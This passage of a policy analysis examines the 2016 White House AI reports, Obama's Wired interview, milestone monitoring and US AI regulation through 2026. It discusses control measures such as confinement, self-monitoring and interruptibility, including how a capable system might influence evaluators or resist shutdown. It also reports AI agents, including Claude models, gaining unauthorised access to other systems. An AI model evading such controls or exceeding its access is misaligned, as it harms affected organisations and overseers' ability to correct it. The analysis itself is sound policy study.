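A simple illustration with invented numbers shows what the claim requires. Suppose a precaution costs c if the fear is false, and saves B, after its own cost, if the fear is true. If the probability that the fear is true is p, the precaution is worth taking when pB is greater than (1 − p)c. With p = 1% and c = 1, the results for two values of B are:

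| Saving if the fear is true (B) | Expected saving (pB) | Expected cost ((1 − p)c) | Worth taking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.99 | No |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.99 | Yes |

The precaution is worth taking once B exceeds 99. So an official who is 99% sure the fear is false should still take some precautions if the possible loss is large enough and the precautions would reduce it.

The NSTC compared what the government should do if the fears were justified (p = 1 in the illustration) with what it should do if they were not (p = 0). Any precaution that takes money or effort and would help is worth taking in the first case and a waste in the second. The two sets of policies can be nearly identical only if almost every available measure is either worth taking for other reasons or would not help. For example, fixing security flaws in current software is worthwhile anyway, and detailed rules for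 a machine that nobody knows how to build probably would not help. The argument therefore depends on how many measures fell into neither group.

Even if B is 1,000, the precaution is worthwhile only if p is at least about 0.1%, and nobody in 2016 had a reliable estimate of p. The NSTC did not mention the survey's results on harm. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist and to divide 100% between five possible long-run effects on humanity. On average, respondents gave 18% to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" and 13% to "on balance bad". The most-cited authors gave 8% and 13%. These figures come from the same unrepresentative sample as the dates, and Müller and Bostrom did not ask how much any policy would reduce the risk. But even 8% is far above 0.1%, so officials could not simply treat the probability as negligible.

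The benefit of early action should include only what the government would gain by not waiting. If officials could see general AI coming and still have time to respond, most precautions could wait. The NSTC planned to watch for milestones, so it had a reason to think it would lose fairly little by waiting, provided the warning came early enough.

The best defence of the NSTC is that it had few specific measures to choose from. Even Bostrom and Soares had advised OSTP against broad regulation. GoodAI, a company trying to build general AI, also responded to OSTP's request. In a passage that MIRI reprinted, JoEllen Lukavec Koester of GoodAI proposed teaching a system small skills gradually, so that developers would have more control over what it used to solve new problems. That suggestion was for engineers and gave the government little to do. Most advocates wanted officials to support research,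 which the NSTC endorsed.

On this reading, "almost exactly the same" describes the choices available in 2016 and would become less accurate as people developed new ones. The NSTC did not say this, list the policies it had compared, or explain what would have to change for the claim to stop being true.

The argument also had exceptions at the time. Mallah had asked for at least 5% of AI funding to go to safety and related work. Five percent of the roughly $1.2 billion that the NSTC estimated for unclassified federal AI research in 2016 would be about $60 million. Some of this work, such as making systems more robust, would be useful even if superintelligence never arrived. But how much to spend on aligning very capable systems depends on how likely they are to be dangerous, as does the case for trying to stop developers from racing each other.

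The argument is harder to apply to federal support for AI research in general. The NSTC recommended a steady increase in federal and private investment, and expected more federal funding to lead to faster progress. Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, said his biggest worry about AI was that there was not enough of it. Faster progress would bring economic benefits, but if superintelligence is a danger, it may also leave less time to solve the goal problem. The passage does not discuss this possibility.

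The conflict may have been small in practice. The NSTC expected private companies to drive most of the progress, and the Future of Life Institute, which was worried about superintelligence, wanted more safety research but did not want to slow AI down. Still, the two sets of policies could differ here, on one of the report's main recommendations.

### Present risks as preparation for later ones

The claim that working on current problems is the best preparation for later ones is partly right. An agency that works on current AI safety hires people who understand the technology and learns what evidence to ask for. Some technical problems are also likely to persist. The NSTC gave the example of image-recognition models that confidently identify an object in what looks like random noise to a person. Research into why that happens could be useful for much more capable systems.

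Other parts of the work are less relevant. Better privacy protection, for example, does not teach anyone how to specify a goal. The report also recommends learning from engineers of aircraft, power plants and bridges, who have long experience of checking that a system meets its specification (verification) and that the specification is what users need (validation). The Department of Transportation planned to allow more uses of self-driving cars and drones as evidence of safe operation built up. This approach works when early failures are small enough to learn from, but a good safety record would be much less reassuring for a system that might later resist correction.

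The NSTC did not argue that superintelligence was impossible. It also gave no evidence that work on current risks would prepare people for it better than studying it directly. Its call for research on longer-term capabilities suggests that it did not think work on current problems would be enough preparation.

### How people responded to the report

Some press coverage made the conclusion sound more dismissive than it was. Engadget's *The White House reveals proposals to research and fund AI* (2016) quoted the line that long-term concerns should have little impact on current policy, but omitted the later line that prudence required some attention to them. It also reported that the White House saw no need at that point for broad regulation of AI research or practice.

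MIRI welcomed the report, although it might have objected as an advocate of work on the goal problem. It noted in its post that the report cited a MIRI paper, the review of 95 AI predictions, so some of the NSTC's evidence against confident forecasts came from people who were worried about superintelligence. MIRI's approval shows that a leading advocate could accept the NSTC's recommendations in 2016. It is weaker evidence for the NSTC's reasoning, because MIRI mainly wanted research and could welcome official support for it whatever the justification.

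Bill Hibbard, who wrote the 2002 book *Super-Intelligent Machines*, was much more critical. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) objected to the statement in the report's summary that many people had compared the promise of AI to the effects of mobile computing. He thought the first appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain were better comparisons. He suspected that officials knowingly understated the impact to avoid alarming the public, but he offered no evidence.

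Hibbard expected such a large change because, he argued, the mind has a physical basis, so technology would inevitably produce brains as good as human ones and then better ones. He did not say when. Even if he was right about the eventual outcome, the NSTC could reply that it was making policy for the near and medium term.

He also described a danger that could arise even if every machine did exactly what its owner wanted. He expected people to grow up with talking machines as constant companions, which would give the machines great power to manipulate them. He thought artificial brains would vary in intelligence as much as ships and buildings vary in size. Wealth would buy intelligence, which would bring more wealth, until a few very intelligent brains made decisions in language that ordinary people could not follow.

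Hibbard's proposals are more of a problem for the NSTC's argument, because someone who expected AI to have only modest effects might reject them. He wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and means of all advanced AI systems. The NSTC had recommended transparency only in narrower cases, such as state and local systems that received federal money. Hibbard accepted that publishing how AI works could help people build dangerous systems, and that companies and governments would complain about losing an advantage. To address the first problem, he proposed that the government detect and analyse powerful AI systems around the world, as it does with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

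Some transparency is useful even for ordinary software. Hibbard mentioned the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which a company hid wrongdoing in software it protected as a trade secret. But a worldwide detection programme would be expensive, intrude on many organisations, and be hard to justify unless AI might become extremely powerful. The NSTC's claim therefore leaves out measures of this kind. Hibbard did not define an advanced system or explain how to detect one, so officials could not have adopted his proposal as written. But he had been calling for transparency and democratic control for years before the report came out, so the idea was already available.

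### The White House Accord of 2026

Ten years later, on 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which contains promises about how the companies would control their most capable models. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes it as a voluntary, one-page agreement. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

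The companies agreed to four layers of control. First, they would monitor models for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks during training and use, and prevent them from hacking or gaining access to systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team would check that the monitoring worked and fix any problems. Third, outside auditors would assess it independently. Fourth, an independent committee of the board would review the audits and make sure the company acted on them. *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), a summary by another law firm, Baker Botts, describes the first layer as tracking "model alignment".

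In 2016 the NSTC had asked companies to keep the government informed about their general progress in AI. The Accord's signatories promised to monitor what their own models do and let outsiders check, which is much closer to what someone worried about loss of control would want.

The name does not mean that the government had accepted the argument about superintelligence. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications. According to MeriTalk's *Trump’s AI Accord Draws Calls for Stronger Agency Resilience*, the order gives the new term the existing legal definition of AI, so the term no longer requires a system that far exceeds human ability, as it did in the 2016 debate.

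The Accord also had a more immediate background. Baker Botts mentions a recent series of cybersecurity breaches by autonomous AI systems, including one in July in which many AI agents gained unauthorised access to the Hugging Face platform. In December the Czech news site iDNES.cz reported in *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) that Trump did not share experts' fears that AI might escape human control and ultimately destroy humanity.

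This gives the NSTC's argument some support. Trump rejected the long-term fear but still wanted companies to monitor their models' alignment, because current systems had already caused harm. But people who disagree about the long-term danger may also disagree about how strict the controls should be. The Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding". Someone who thought a catastrophe was reasonably likely would have a stronger reason to make the controls compulsory and accept their cost.

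The Accord is also poor evidence of what the Obama administration could have done, because in 2016 there were no comparable models for companies to monitor or auditors to examine. The Accord does show that more policies can become available over time, so a government that relied on the NSTC's argument would need to check regularly whether that argument still held.

The signatories met administration officials on 3 December 2026 to discuss how to carry out the agreement. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed to form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a process for introducing the controls by 31 December. They also committed to having minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 and aimed to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance. A federal Super Intelligence Force,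 which Trump announced on 4 October, was due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, around early February.

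## Obama's remarks and the plan to watch for signs of general AI

The NSTC could put off most precautions against general AI only if officials would notice in time that it was approaching. Obama made the same assumption when he joked in *Wired* that somebody should be ready to pull the plug. The NSTC planned how officials would notice, listing the kinds of advance to look for and recommending who should report them.

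### The *Wired* interview

Obama guest-edited the November 2016 issue of *Wired* and chose Joi Ito, the director of the MIT Media Lab, to discuss AI with him, according to MIT News. The magazine's editor, Scott Dadich, moderated. The conversation went online the same day as the NSTC's report, but the three men had met at the White House in August, according to Slice of MIT's *Media Lab Director Joi Ito on Obama and AI*.

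Obama distinguished "generalized AI" from "specialized AI" (general and narrow AI). He thought most people got their idea of AI from science fiction, where computers become smarter than people, decide that people are not very useful, and drug them or trap them in the Matrix. In the extract in Chorus.fm's *Barack Obama on AI, Medical Research, Self Driving Cars and the Future*, he said that generalized AI was still "a reasonably long way away", an impression he attributed to his top science advisers. They probably included John Holdren, who signed the covering letter of the NSTC's report, so the interview is not independent support for the report's timescale.

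Obama still considered general AI worth thinking about, because it stretches the imagination and raises questions about choice and free will that also matter for specialized AI. The NSTC made the reverse argument, that work on current systems would prepare people for later ones. Obama's reason would hold even if general AI were impossible, so it was not a reason for officials to prepare for general AI.

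Obama's account of the danger also differed from Bostrom's. In the science fiction version Obama described, the machine forms a low opinion of people. Bostrom's example is a machine that maximises paperclips, which could be dangerous without having any opinion of people.

Obama told his national security team not to worry "as much yet" about machines taking over the world, which postponed the concern without dismissing it. Some of the press still took the interview as reassurance. Splinter's *President Obama is worried about robots taking your job, not your life* congratulated the science advisers and reported that Obama did not expect self-aware robots to kill people off. Obama had said that most people worried about losing their jobs to machines, not about a singularity.

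### Hostile users and badly chosen goals

Obama gave that instruction while answering a question from Dadich, who had mentioned Musk's and Bostrom's fear that AI might outpace people's ability to understand it. The Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre, reprinted the exchange. Obama began with specialized AI, which he thought posed a more immediate and solvable problem. If a computer could play Go, he said, an algorithm that maximised profits on the New York Stock Exchange was probably within sight, and whoever had it first could bring down the market. His second example was an algorithm whose task was to penetrate the nuclear codes and work out how to launch missiles. If that was its only job, and it taught itself and was very effective, "then you've got problems".

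Obama concluded that his team should worry about hostile groups using AI to break into other systems. He saw this as conceptually similar to existing cybersecurity work, though defenders would have to improve because attackers would become more capable.

The nuclear example is about misuse, because the algorithm does exactly what its user wants and the danger comes from the user. But Obama did recognise part of the argument about superintelligence, because he assumed that a system highly skilled at its one task would not consider whether the task was a good idea. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is a more general version of the same point.

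The stock market example is closer to the goal problem. A trader who tells a system to maximise profits probably does not want the exchange to collapse, since that could wipe out the trader's own gains. If the system caused a crash, it would be because nobody had included market stability in its objective, just as nobody had told the cleaning robot to avoid the vase. Obama did not identify this problem or say whether the crash would be deliberate. He presented it as a danger of one person or organisation getting the technology first.

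Better cybersecurity keeps hostile people out, and it would also hinder a badly directed AI system that tried to enter someone else's network. But it does not correct the system's objective, and it offers little protection if the system already runs inside the organisation it harms.

Events in 2026 did not fit neatly into either of the categories Obama gave his team. Singharia reported in *'Can be dangerous': Barack Obama joins AI warning chorus* that the AI company Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The cases came to light through Anthropic's safety testing, and the company said they caused no damage. They fell outside both categories because no hostile actor had sent the models and the models were not taking over the world. The stronger defences Obama advised would have helped the organisations concerned,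 but Anthropic also needed to find out why its models had behaved in a way the company did not want.

Goals came up again when Obama and Ito discussed self-driving cars. In the extracts published in ETCentric's *President Obama and MIT Media Lab Director Talk Future of AI*, Obama describes a car that can avoid a pedestrian only by hitting a wall and killing its occupant, and asks who sets the rules for that choice. Ito wanted to know how to build society's values into AI. They were mostly asking whose values a machine should follow. Goal alignment also requires making the machine follow those values once people have agreed on them. The designers of the robot vacuum cleaner failed at this even though nobody disputed that the floor should be clean.

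Obama wanted a "relatively light touch" from government while AI was young, along with heavy investment in research. He said the space programme had once taken half a percent of GDP, equivalent to about $80 billion a year, whereas the government was probably spending less than $1 billion a year on AI. He argued that public funding was necessary if AI was to represent the values of a diverse community. More public money could give more people a say in what AI systems are for, but it would not solve the technical problem unless some of it went to research on that problem. Obama was talking about AI research in general.

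### Pulling the plug

Ito generally agreed with Obama's priorities but added that a few people thought there was a fairly high chance of general AI within ten years. Ito believed it would take a dozen or two breakthroughs, and that people could monitor when these were likely to happen. Obama replied that somebody would have to stay close to the power cord and, "right when you see it about to happen", yank it out of the wall.

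Obama was laughing when he talked about pulling the power cord, so this was not a policy proposal. But any plan to watch and wait needs a recognisable sign and a response that works, and he took both for granted. The person nearest the cord would probably work for a company that did not want to switch off a valuable product. A sufficiently capable system might also resist being switched off, which is why Bostrom had asked OSTP weeks earlier to fund research on interruptibility.

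Obama also offered a more serious model, pandemic preparedness, in remarks that Schneier (2016) reproduced in the security blog post *President Obama Talks About AI Risk, Cybersecurity, and More*. Obama said he spent a lot of time worrying about pandemics. Because walls cannot keep out a lethal airborne flu, he said, governments need public health systems around the world, triggers that show when something is emerging, and quick procedures for responding and making vaccines. He thought much of this could help in thinking about threats from AI.

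One of Schneier's readers added that an immune system can be too weak, but it can also attack the body it is supposed to protect. The same applies to warnings about general AI, since a false alarm could halt useful work and make officials less willing to believe the next warning.

The comparison with pandemics is useful because it pairs each trigger with a response. But laboratories can respond quickly to a new flu because they have identified earlier viruses and made vaccines against them. In 2016 nobody had experience controlling a general AI, so a quick procedure for one would have required research done in advance.

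Dadich also asked whether AI might start a new kind of arms race. Obama answered that international norms and ways to verify them were in their infancy, for cybersecurity generally and AI in particular. He thought the United States should offer to restrain itself if other countries did the same, although he doubted that Russia, China and Iran always shared its values. His answer was closer to what Mallah and Soares had requested than the NSTC's discussion of superintelligence was, though he was thinking mainly about cyberattacks.

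### Three kinds of milestone

The NSTC set out its plan for monitoring AI on pages 23 and 24 of its policy report. It considered several ways to forecast progress, including repeated surveys of experts, prediction markets with money at stake, and analysis of trends in publications and patents. A repeated survey could reveal a change in expert opinion even if nobody trusted the dates respondents predicted.

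The National Science and Technology Council also saw particular value in research to identify milestones, meaning advances that could represent or foreshadow a large leap in AI's abilities. When officials asked researchers what to look for, they tended to get three types of answer:

- Broader tasks: narrow AI gradually expands until a single system can handle many less structured tasks. The NSTC's example was a robot as capable as a person at the full range of routine housecleaning.
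- One method for many problems: researchers gradually unify the separate methods that AI relies on. A milestone would be a single method that works across a range of applications that used to need several.
- Specific technical challenges: progress on a hard problem opens up new routes. The problem researchers mentioned most often was transfer learning, in which a system applies what it has learned from one task to others. For example, a model trained to translate English into Spanish might then learn much more quickly to translate Chinese into French or to write poetry in Russian.

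These answers reflect different theories of how general AI would come about. For instance, if it arrived through a breakthrough on a specific problem, household robots might not steadily improve over a long period first. The NSTC called the answers distinct but related and did not rank them. It also did not estimate how much time would remain between a milestone and general AI, which is what an official would most need to know.

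### The milestones since 2016

The translation example began to come true almost at once. In November 2016, Melvin Johnson and colleagues at Google described a model trained to translate Portuguese into English and English into Spanish. It could also translate Portuguese into Spanish, although its training included no examples of that pair.

Language models now translate Chinese into French, write Russian poetry and do many other tasks, so their results go well beyond the NSTC's example. It is less clear whether this is transfer learning in the sense the NSTC described. Developers train these models on huge collections of text that already contain Russian poems and documents in Chinese and French, so part of the ability comes from very broad training rather than from applying one skill to another. An official deciding whether to report the milestone could have argued for or against reporting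 it.

The second kind of milestone was harder to recognise when it occurred. In June 2017 Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer, a neural network design, and tested it on translation and on analysing the grammar of English sentences. Over the next few years, other researchers used transformers to generate text, classify images and predict the structure of proteins, tasks the field had previously handled with different methods. This is close to what the NSTC had in mind, but an official reading the paper in 2017 would mainly have seen a better translation system.

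Robots have been slower to reach the housecleaning milestone. In October 2025, 1X opened orders for NEO, a humanoid robot for the home, with deliveries planned for 2026. 1X planned to have a human operator remotely guide NEO through chores it could not do on its own. A robot that needs this help cannot yet do the full range of housecleaning as well as a person.

When OpenAI released its Astra model on 3 September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as general AI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Almost exactly ten years earlier, Ito had mentioned the few people who expected general AI within a decade. Brockman had a commercial interest in the claim.

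People can evidently begin a serious dispute over whether general AI exists before a robot can clean a house unaided. The NSTC defined general AI by its performance on cognitive tasks, but cleaning also requires dexterity and balance. Such a robot might therefore arrive after general AI, too late to serve as a warning.

### Recommendations 10 to 12

Recommendation 10, one of three the NSTC attached to its monitoring plan, asked its AI subcommittee to monitor developments and report regularly to senior officials, especially about milestones. The subcommittee was to update the list of milestones as knowledge and expert opinion changed, and to consider reporting to the public when appropriate. It was well placed to do this because its members represented 20 departments and agencies, including the CIA and the National Security Agency, as well as seven White House offices.

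Recommendation 11 was that the government monitor AI in other countries. According to the report's summary, early warning of important changes abroad would be useful in case US policy had to change in response. Recommendation 12 was that companies keep the government informed about their general progress, including how likely they were to reach milestones soon.

The NSTC had a good reason to involve companies. It noted that most basic AI research came from academics and commercial laboratories that regularly published their findings. If competition made the companies more secretive, officials would find it harder to follow progress, and the public might become more worried. But a company that hides its work from competitors is also less likely to answer a voluntary request for information, so such requests would become less effective as secrecy made them more necessary.

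The NSTC did more than express an interest in the long term, because it gave these specific tasks to named bodies. But the tasks ended with a report, and the NSTC did not say what any official should do after learning that a milestone was close.

### What later administrations did

Recommendation 15 called for a follow-on report about automation and jobs by the end of 2016, and the White House published it that December. Recommendation 10 called only for regular reports, and the administration that was supposed to receive them left office in January 2017.

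The subcommittee does not appear to have published any report on the milestones since then. The NSTC had asked it only to consider informing the public, so it may have briefed officials privately. In 2019, under President Trump, the NSTC published a progress report on AI research, but the report described federal research projects and did not track signs of general AI.

President Biden made some reporting compulsory through his executive order of 30 October 2023, which used the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require information from companies developing the most powerful models, initially those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Companies had to report their training activities, how they protected their models from theft, and the results of safety tests. The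 order's definition of a dangerous model included one that could evade human control through deception, which made the concern about control part of a federal reporting duty.

The duty lasted less than 15 months. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He could do this without a vote in Congress because the duty rested only on an executive order.

The federal government also developed its own ability to test models. In October 2024, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, presented a National Security Memorandum on AI, calling it the country's first strategy for harnessing AI's power and managing its risks (*Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, 2024). The memorandum made the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute the main government contact for companies that volunteered their models for testing. In June 2025, the Trump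 administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and added the job of assessing foreign systems. This resembles what Recommendation 11 proposed, though the center tests particular models and does not look for milestones on the way to general AI.

States introduced their own mandatory reporting. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include loss of control that injures or kills someone. The largest developers must also send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models to the office. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December and effective 1 January 2027,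 requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

These duties address the secrecy problem better than Recommendation 12 did, because a company cannot decline to comply. The California summaries are especially relevant, since a laboratory may use a powerful model for months before outsiders know about it. But neither Biden's order nor the two state laws required a company to say how close it was to general AI.

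That omission makes some sense because incidents are easier to report than milestones. People can agree that a model broke into a network and still disagree about whether it is a general AI. But an incident report arrives after something has gone wrong, and the NSTC wanted a sign beforehand. The risk summaries come closer to providing one, though they depend on the company's own judgement of its models.

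### Obama's later views

Obama came to want more government involvement than he had in 2016. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Pres. Obama talks AI copyright lawsuits with Nilay Patel on Decoder* (2023), he said in a November 2023 interview that began with Biden's order that countries would need shared rules and standards because the internet crosses borders. In the Obama Foundation's *President Obama calls for public oversight of AI, warns of disruption ahead*, he calls for a public regulatory structure and says he has not yet seen an effective one. He lists safeguards for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) among the issues that deserve public attention.

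In September 2026, Obama warned that AI could be "dangerous" if not properly managed, according to Reuters' *Obama voices caution on AI, urges Democrats to tackle it, NYT says* (2026). Singharia's article quotes him as worried that AI was "moving very fast in private hands". He urged Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, to start a public discussion if the party won the chamber, and wanted 2028 presidential candidates to have a plan for AI's safety risks and economic effects.

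Obama's examples of harm in the foundation's article were mostly lost jobs, misinformation and the concentration of benefits in a few companies, so these remarks do not show that he had accepted the argument about superintelligence. But his concern about private control is relevant to the monitoring plan. Ito had noted in 2016 that businesses owned most of the billion-dollar laboratories, and the government can monitor those laboratories only as closely as the companies or the law allows.

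### Whether a warning would leave enough time

A warning helps only if it leaves people enough time to respond. Suppose a milestone appears L years before general AI, people need D years to recognise it and decide what to do, and the response takes R years. The warning comes early enough if L is at least D + R.

The time needed varies enormously with the response. Recent American experience gives some rough figures for R:

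| Response | Time needed once someone decides to act |
|---|---|
| Federal reporting duty | 90 days, the deadline in Biden's order |
| State reporting law | About three months from signature to effect in California, and a year in New York |
| New safety method | 15 years or more from laboratory to mature industrial use, if it takes as long as other major advances in computer science |

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Biden signed his executive order on AI 11 months later. If the government takes about a year to respond to a sign of general AI, about 15 months' warning would be enough to put a federal reporting duty in place, but developing a safety method from scratch would require about 16 years' warning. If general AI arrived in 2036, the end of the period covered by Holdren and Smith's prediction, the sign would have had to appear by 2020 to leave time for such a method.

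D could also be much longer than a year. In October 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, published the essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He drew on a 1960s experiment in which smoke entered a room where people were filling in questionnaires. Of the people who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those who were with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm works because everyone knows everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He expected no comparable signal for general AI, only ambiguous advances that experts would keep arguing about.

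An official list of milestones could have provided part of what Yudkowsky thought was missing, because a government announcement is public and people can agree in advance on what it means. The NSTC's list was too vague for that, since it named no test a system had to pass, and it was meant mainly for senior officials. The possible disagreements over transfer learning and Astra are the kind he predicted.

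The NSTC has a partial answer to the objection about time, because it supported research on longer-term capabilities without waiting for a milestone. If that research went well, officials might need only a short warning to put the results into practice. Monitoring would then supplement preparation, as it does in public health. The strength of this answer depends on how much relevant research the government funded.

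Another possible answer is to increase L by slowing AI development. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposed that the world delay superintelligence until 2040 to give itself time to get ready, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders went further that September. He announced legislation to permanently ban superintelligence and renewed his call to pause advanced AI development.

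A delay would be harmful if the fear turned out to be false, and it would be hard to maintain if other countries carried on. It would also require someone with the power to order it. The NSTC's plan gave nobody that power and did not specify which milestone should lead officials to ask for it.

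## Value alignment in the White House research plan

The policy report supported research on the challenges of longer-term AI capabilities, but its discussion of superintelligence did not say what researchers should study. Its companion document, *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), did. In it, the National Science and Technology Council set out seven strategies for federally funded research and included long-term safety and value alignment in the fourth. The plan "received less press" than the policy report, according to the Computing Community Consortium (2016), which represents American computing researchers.

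In June 2016, the subcommittee behind the policy report asked NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, to produce the plan. NITRD formed a task force under Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation (NSF) and Jason Matheny, the director of IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies. Matheny had previously worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, and in 2007 he published a paper on reducing the risk of human extinction. His background may help explain why the plan covers value alignment, but the plan does not record who drafted which part.

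### Misspecified goals and self-improving systems

The fourth strategy, on making AI systems safe and secure, begins with four sources of difficulty: surroundings too complex to test exhaustively, behaviour that emerges as a system keeps learning after release, unpredictable human users, and "goal misspecification". The task force explained that human goals are hard to translate into computer instructions, so the programmed goals "may not match the goals that were intended by the programmer". This is the same problem as the robot vacuum cleaner's, and the task force described it as an ordinary engineering difficulty. The word "superintelligence" does not appear in the plan.

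The task force then called for more investment in five areas, the last of which was long-term AI safety and value alignment. It covered this area in a two-sentence paragraph. In the first sentence, it said that AI systems may eventually be capable of "recursive self-improvement", meaning that the software substantially changes itself without human programmers. In the second, it listed four research topics that would help keep such systems safe.

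The paragraph therefore justifies alignment research by citing the prospect of self-modifying software, although a system can pursue the wrong goal without changing its own code. A reader who thinks recursive self-improvement is impossible might ignore the whole list, even though some of its topics would help with the misspecified goals described two pages earlier.

### The four research topics

The task force wanted self-monitoring architectures, which check whether a system's behaviour is still consistent with its designers' original goals. Elsewhere in the plan, it described one possible design, in which a separate monitor assesses what the main system is about to do. Such a monitor could catch a system drifting from its goal, but it needs a description of that goal to check against. If the designers got the description wrong, as they did with the vacuum cleaner, the monitor would accept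 the wrong behaviour. A system that can rewrite its own software must also be unable to alter the monitor.

The second topic was confinement strategies, which prevent a system from getting out while people evaluate it, for example by running it on a computer with no network connection. Computer scientists had studied confinement since the 1970s, when the concern was that a program might leak its user's data. A system that may be more capable than its evaluators is harder to confine, because they have to read its output to learn anything, and the output may influence them. Good behaviour in confinement is also limited evidence of how the system would behave outside, where it has different opportunities.

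The third topic, value learning, was the only one of Bostrom's four proposed topics to appear in the paragraph. Value learning would spare designers from writing down a complete goal, but what a system infers about its users depends on what it assumes about human error. Suppose a cleaning robot sees that its owner has left papers on a desk, and initially thinks it equally likely that she wants them there or wants the desk tidy. If she wants them there, she leaves them out 80% of the time. The robot's conclusion then depends on how often it expects her to leave them out when she would prefer a tidy desk:

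| Chance that she leaves the papers out although she wants a tidy desk | Robot's estimate that she wants the papers left there |
|---|---|
| 20% (she is usually careful) | 80% |
| 60% (she is usually too busy) | 57% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate a real difficulty. The same behaviour supports different conclusions about a person's values, and more observations will not show which conclusion is correct if the robot is wrong about how people make mistakes. It is also unclear whose values the robot should learn. The task force referred to users' values in this topic and to designers' goals in the first, and the two may conflict.

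Finally, the task force asked for value frameworks that are "provably resistant to self-modification", so that a system would keep its values however much it rewrote itself. According to Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, most agents would try to preserve their goals anyway, but a proof would rule out mistakes they could make while rewriting themselves.

Such a proof is hard to construct. In a 2013 report for MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff considered a machine that reasons in a formal system T and is designing a successor that would take an action only after proving in T that the action is safe. To approve the successor without checking every future action, the machine must accept that whatever T proves safe is safe. But Löb's theorem shows that T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only if it can already prove P. The machine would therefore have to prove each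 of its successor's actions safe in advance, which defeats much of the purpose of building a more capable successor. It could approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system, but then each generation's system would be weaker than the one before.

A solution would also carry a risk, because a system with the wrong values would preserve those too. The task force asked only for resistance to changes that the system itself makes, so a design could still let people correct it. But the list does not include ensuring that a system accepts correction or shutdown, which Bostrom had proposed as "interruptibility". The nearest equivalent is the plan's observation, in its discussion of trust, that people tend to trust complex systems when they can regain control of them, as with a vehicle's manual controls.

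### The works it cites

The paragraph on value alignment has no footnotes, but the call for investment that introduces the five areas cites four works. Two are *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the research agenda by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark. The third is a 2015 article by Tom Dietterich and Eric Horvitz, who were less worried about superintelligence but discussed systems that carry out instructions too literally, as in the story of the sorcerer's apprentice. The fourth is a survey by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy of proposed responses to catastrophic risk from general AI. It covers both confinement and ways to give machines safe values, so some of the list may come from it. The footnote misspells Yampolskiy's name and gives Sotala's as "K. S."

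The third strategy, on ethics and law, quotes the Future of Life Institute's research priorities on the need to decide what good behaviour means in each field. The task force noted that ethical questions vary with culture, religion and belief. It proposed training data that includes difficult moral cases labelled with a judgement, much as AAAI had suggested to OSTP. Such data would help a system follow values people have already agreed on, but someone would still have to choose the labels.

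### General AI as a research goal

The task force also encouraged research towards general AI, the kind of system for which alignment would matter most. The first strategy, on long-term research, includes a section on pursuing "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which would be as flexible and versatile as human intelligence in learning, language, reasoning, creativity and planning.

The task force wrote that existing systems were far from general AI, which most AI researchers thought was decades away. It concluded that reaching general AI would require a long, sustained research effort. The policy report treated the same timescale as a reason for superintelligence to have little influence on policy. These conclusions are compatible, but officials were using the long timescale as a reason both to start work on the capability and not to worry much about the danger.

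The policy report's figure of 15 years or more from laboratory to mature use was a reason to start on the safeguards early. The plan's examples took even longer. The task force dated the foundations of the World Wide Web and deep learning to the 1960s and wrote that both needed more than 30 years of research to mature. It did not apply these timelines to safety or propose that safety research keep pace with research on general AI.

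The two kinds of research overlap. The task force described a possible "third wave" of AI, in which systems would handle broader tasks and also explain the basis and reliability of their answers. Such explanations would help people check a system's goals. Value learning, in turn, makes a machine more useful, because the machine can predict what people want. Funding general AI does not automatically make it more dangerous, but the plan leaves the balance between the two kinds of research to whoever awards the grants.

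### What the plan could require

The plan did not set research agendas for individual agencies, which could pursue its objectives as far as their missions, legal powers and budgets allowed. It also provided no new money. The $1.1 billion it mentions is what the government had already spent on unclassified AI research in 2015, and there is no separate figure for safety.

The plan made two recommendations. One was to study the research workforce. The other was for agencies to work through NITRD on a framework for carrying out the plan; it said that funding programmes "may need to be established" and that NITRD should consider forming a working group on AI. Neither recommendation had a deadline, and no agency was responsible for value alignment. The task force went further than the policy report, which gave only general support to long-term research, by making value alignment a federal research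 priority, but an agency could ignore that priority without violating the plan.

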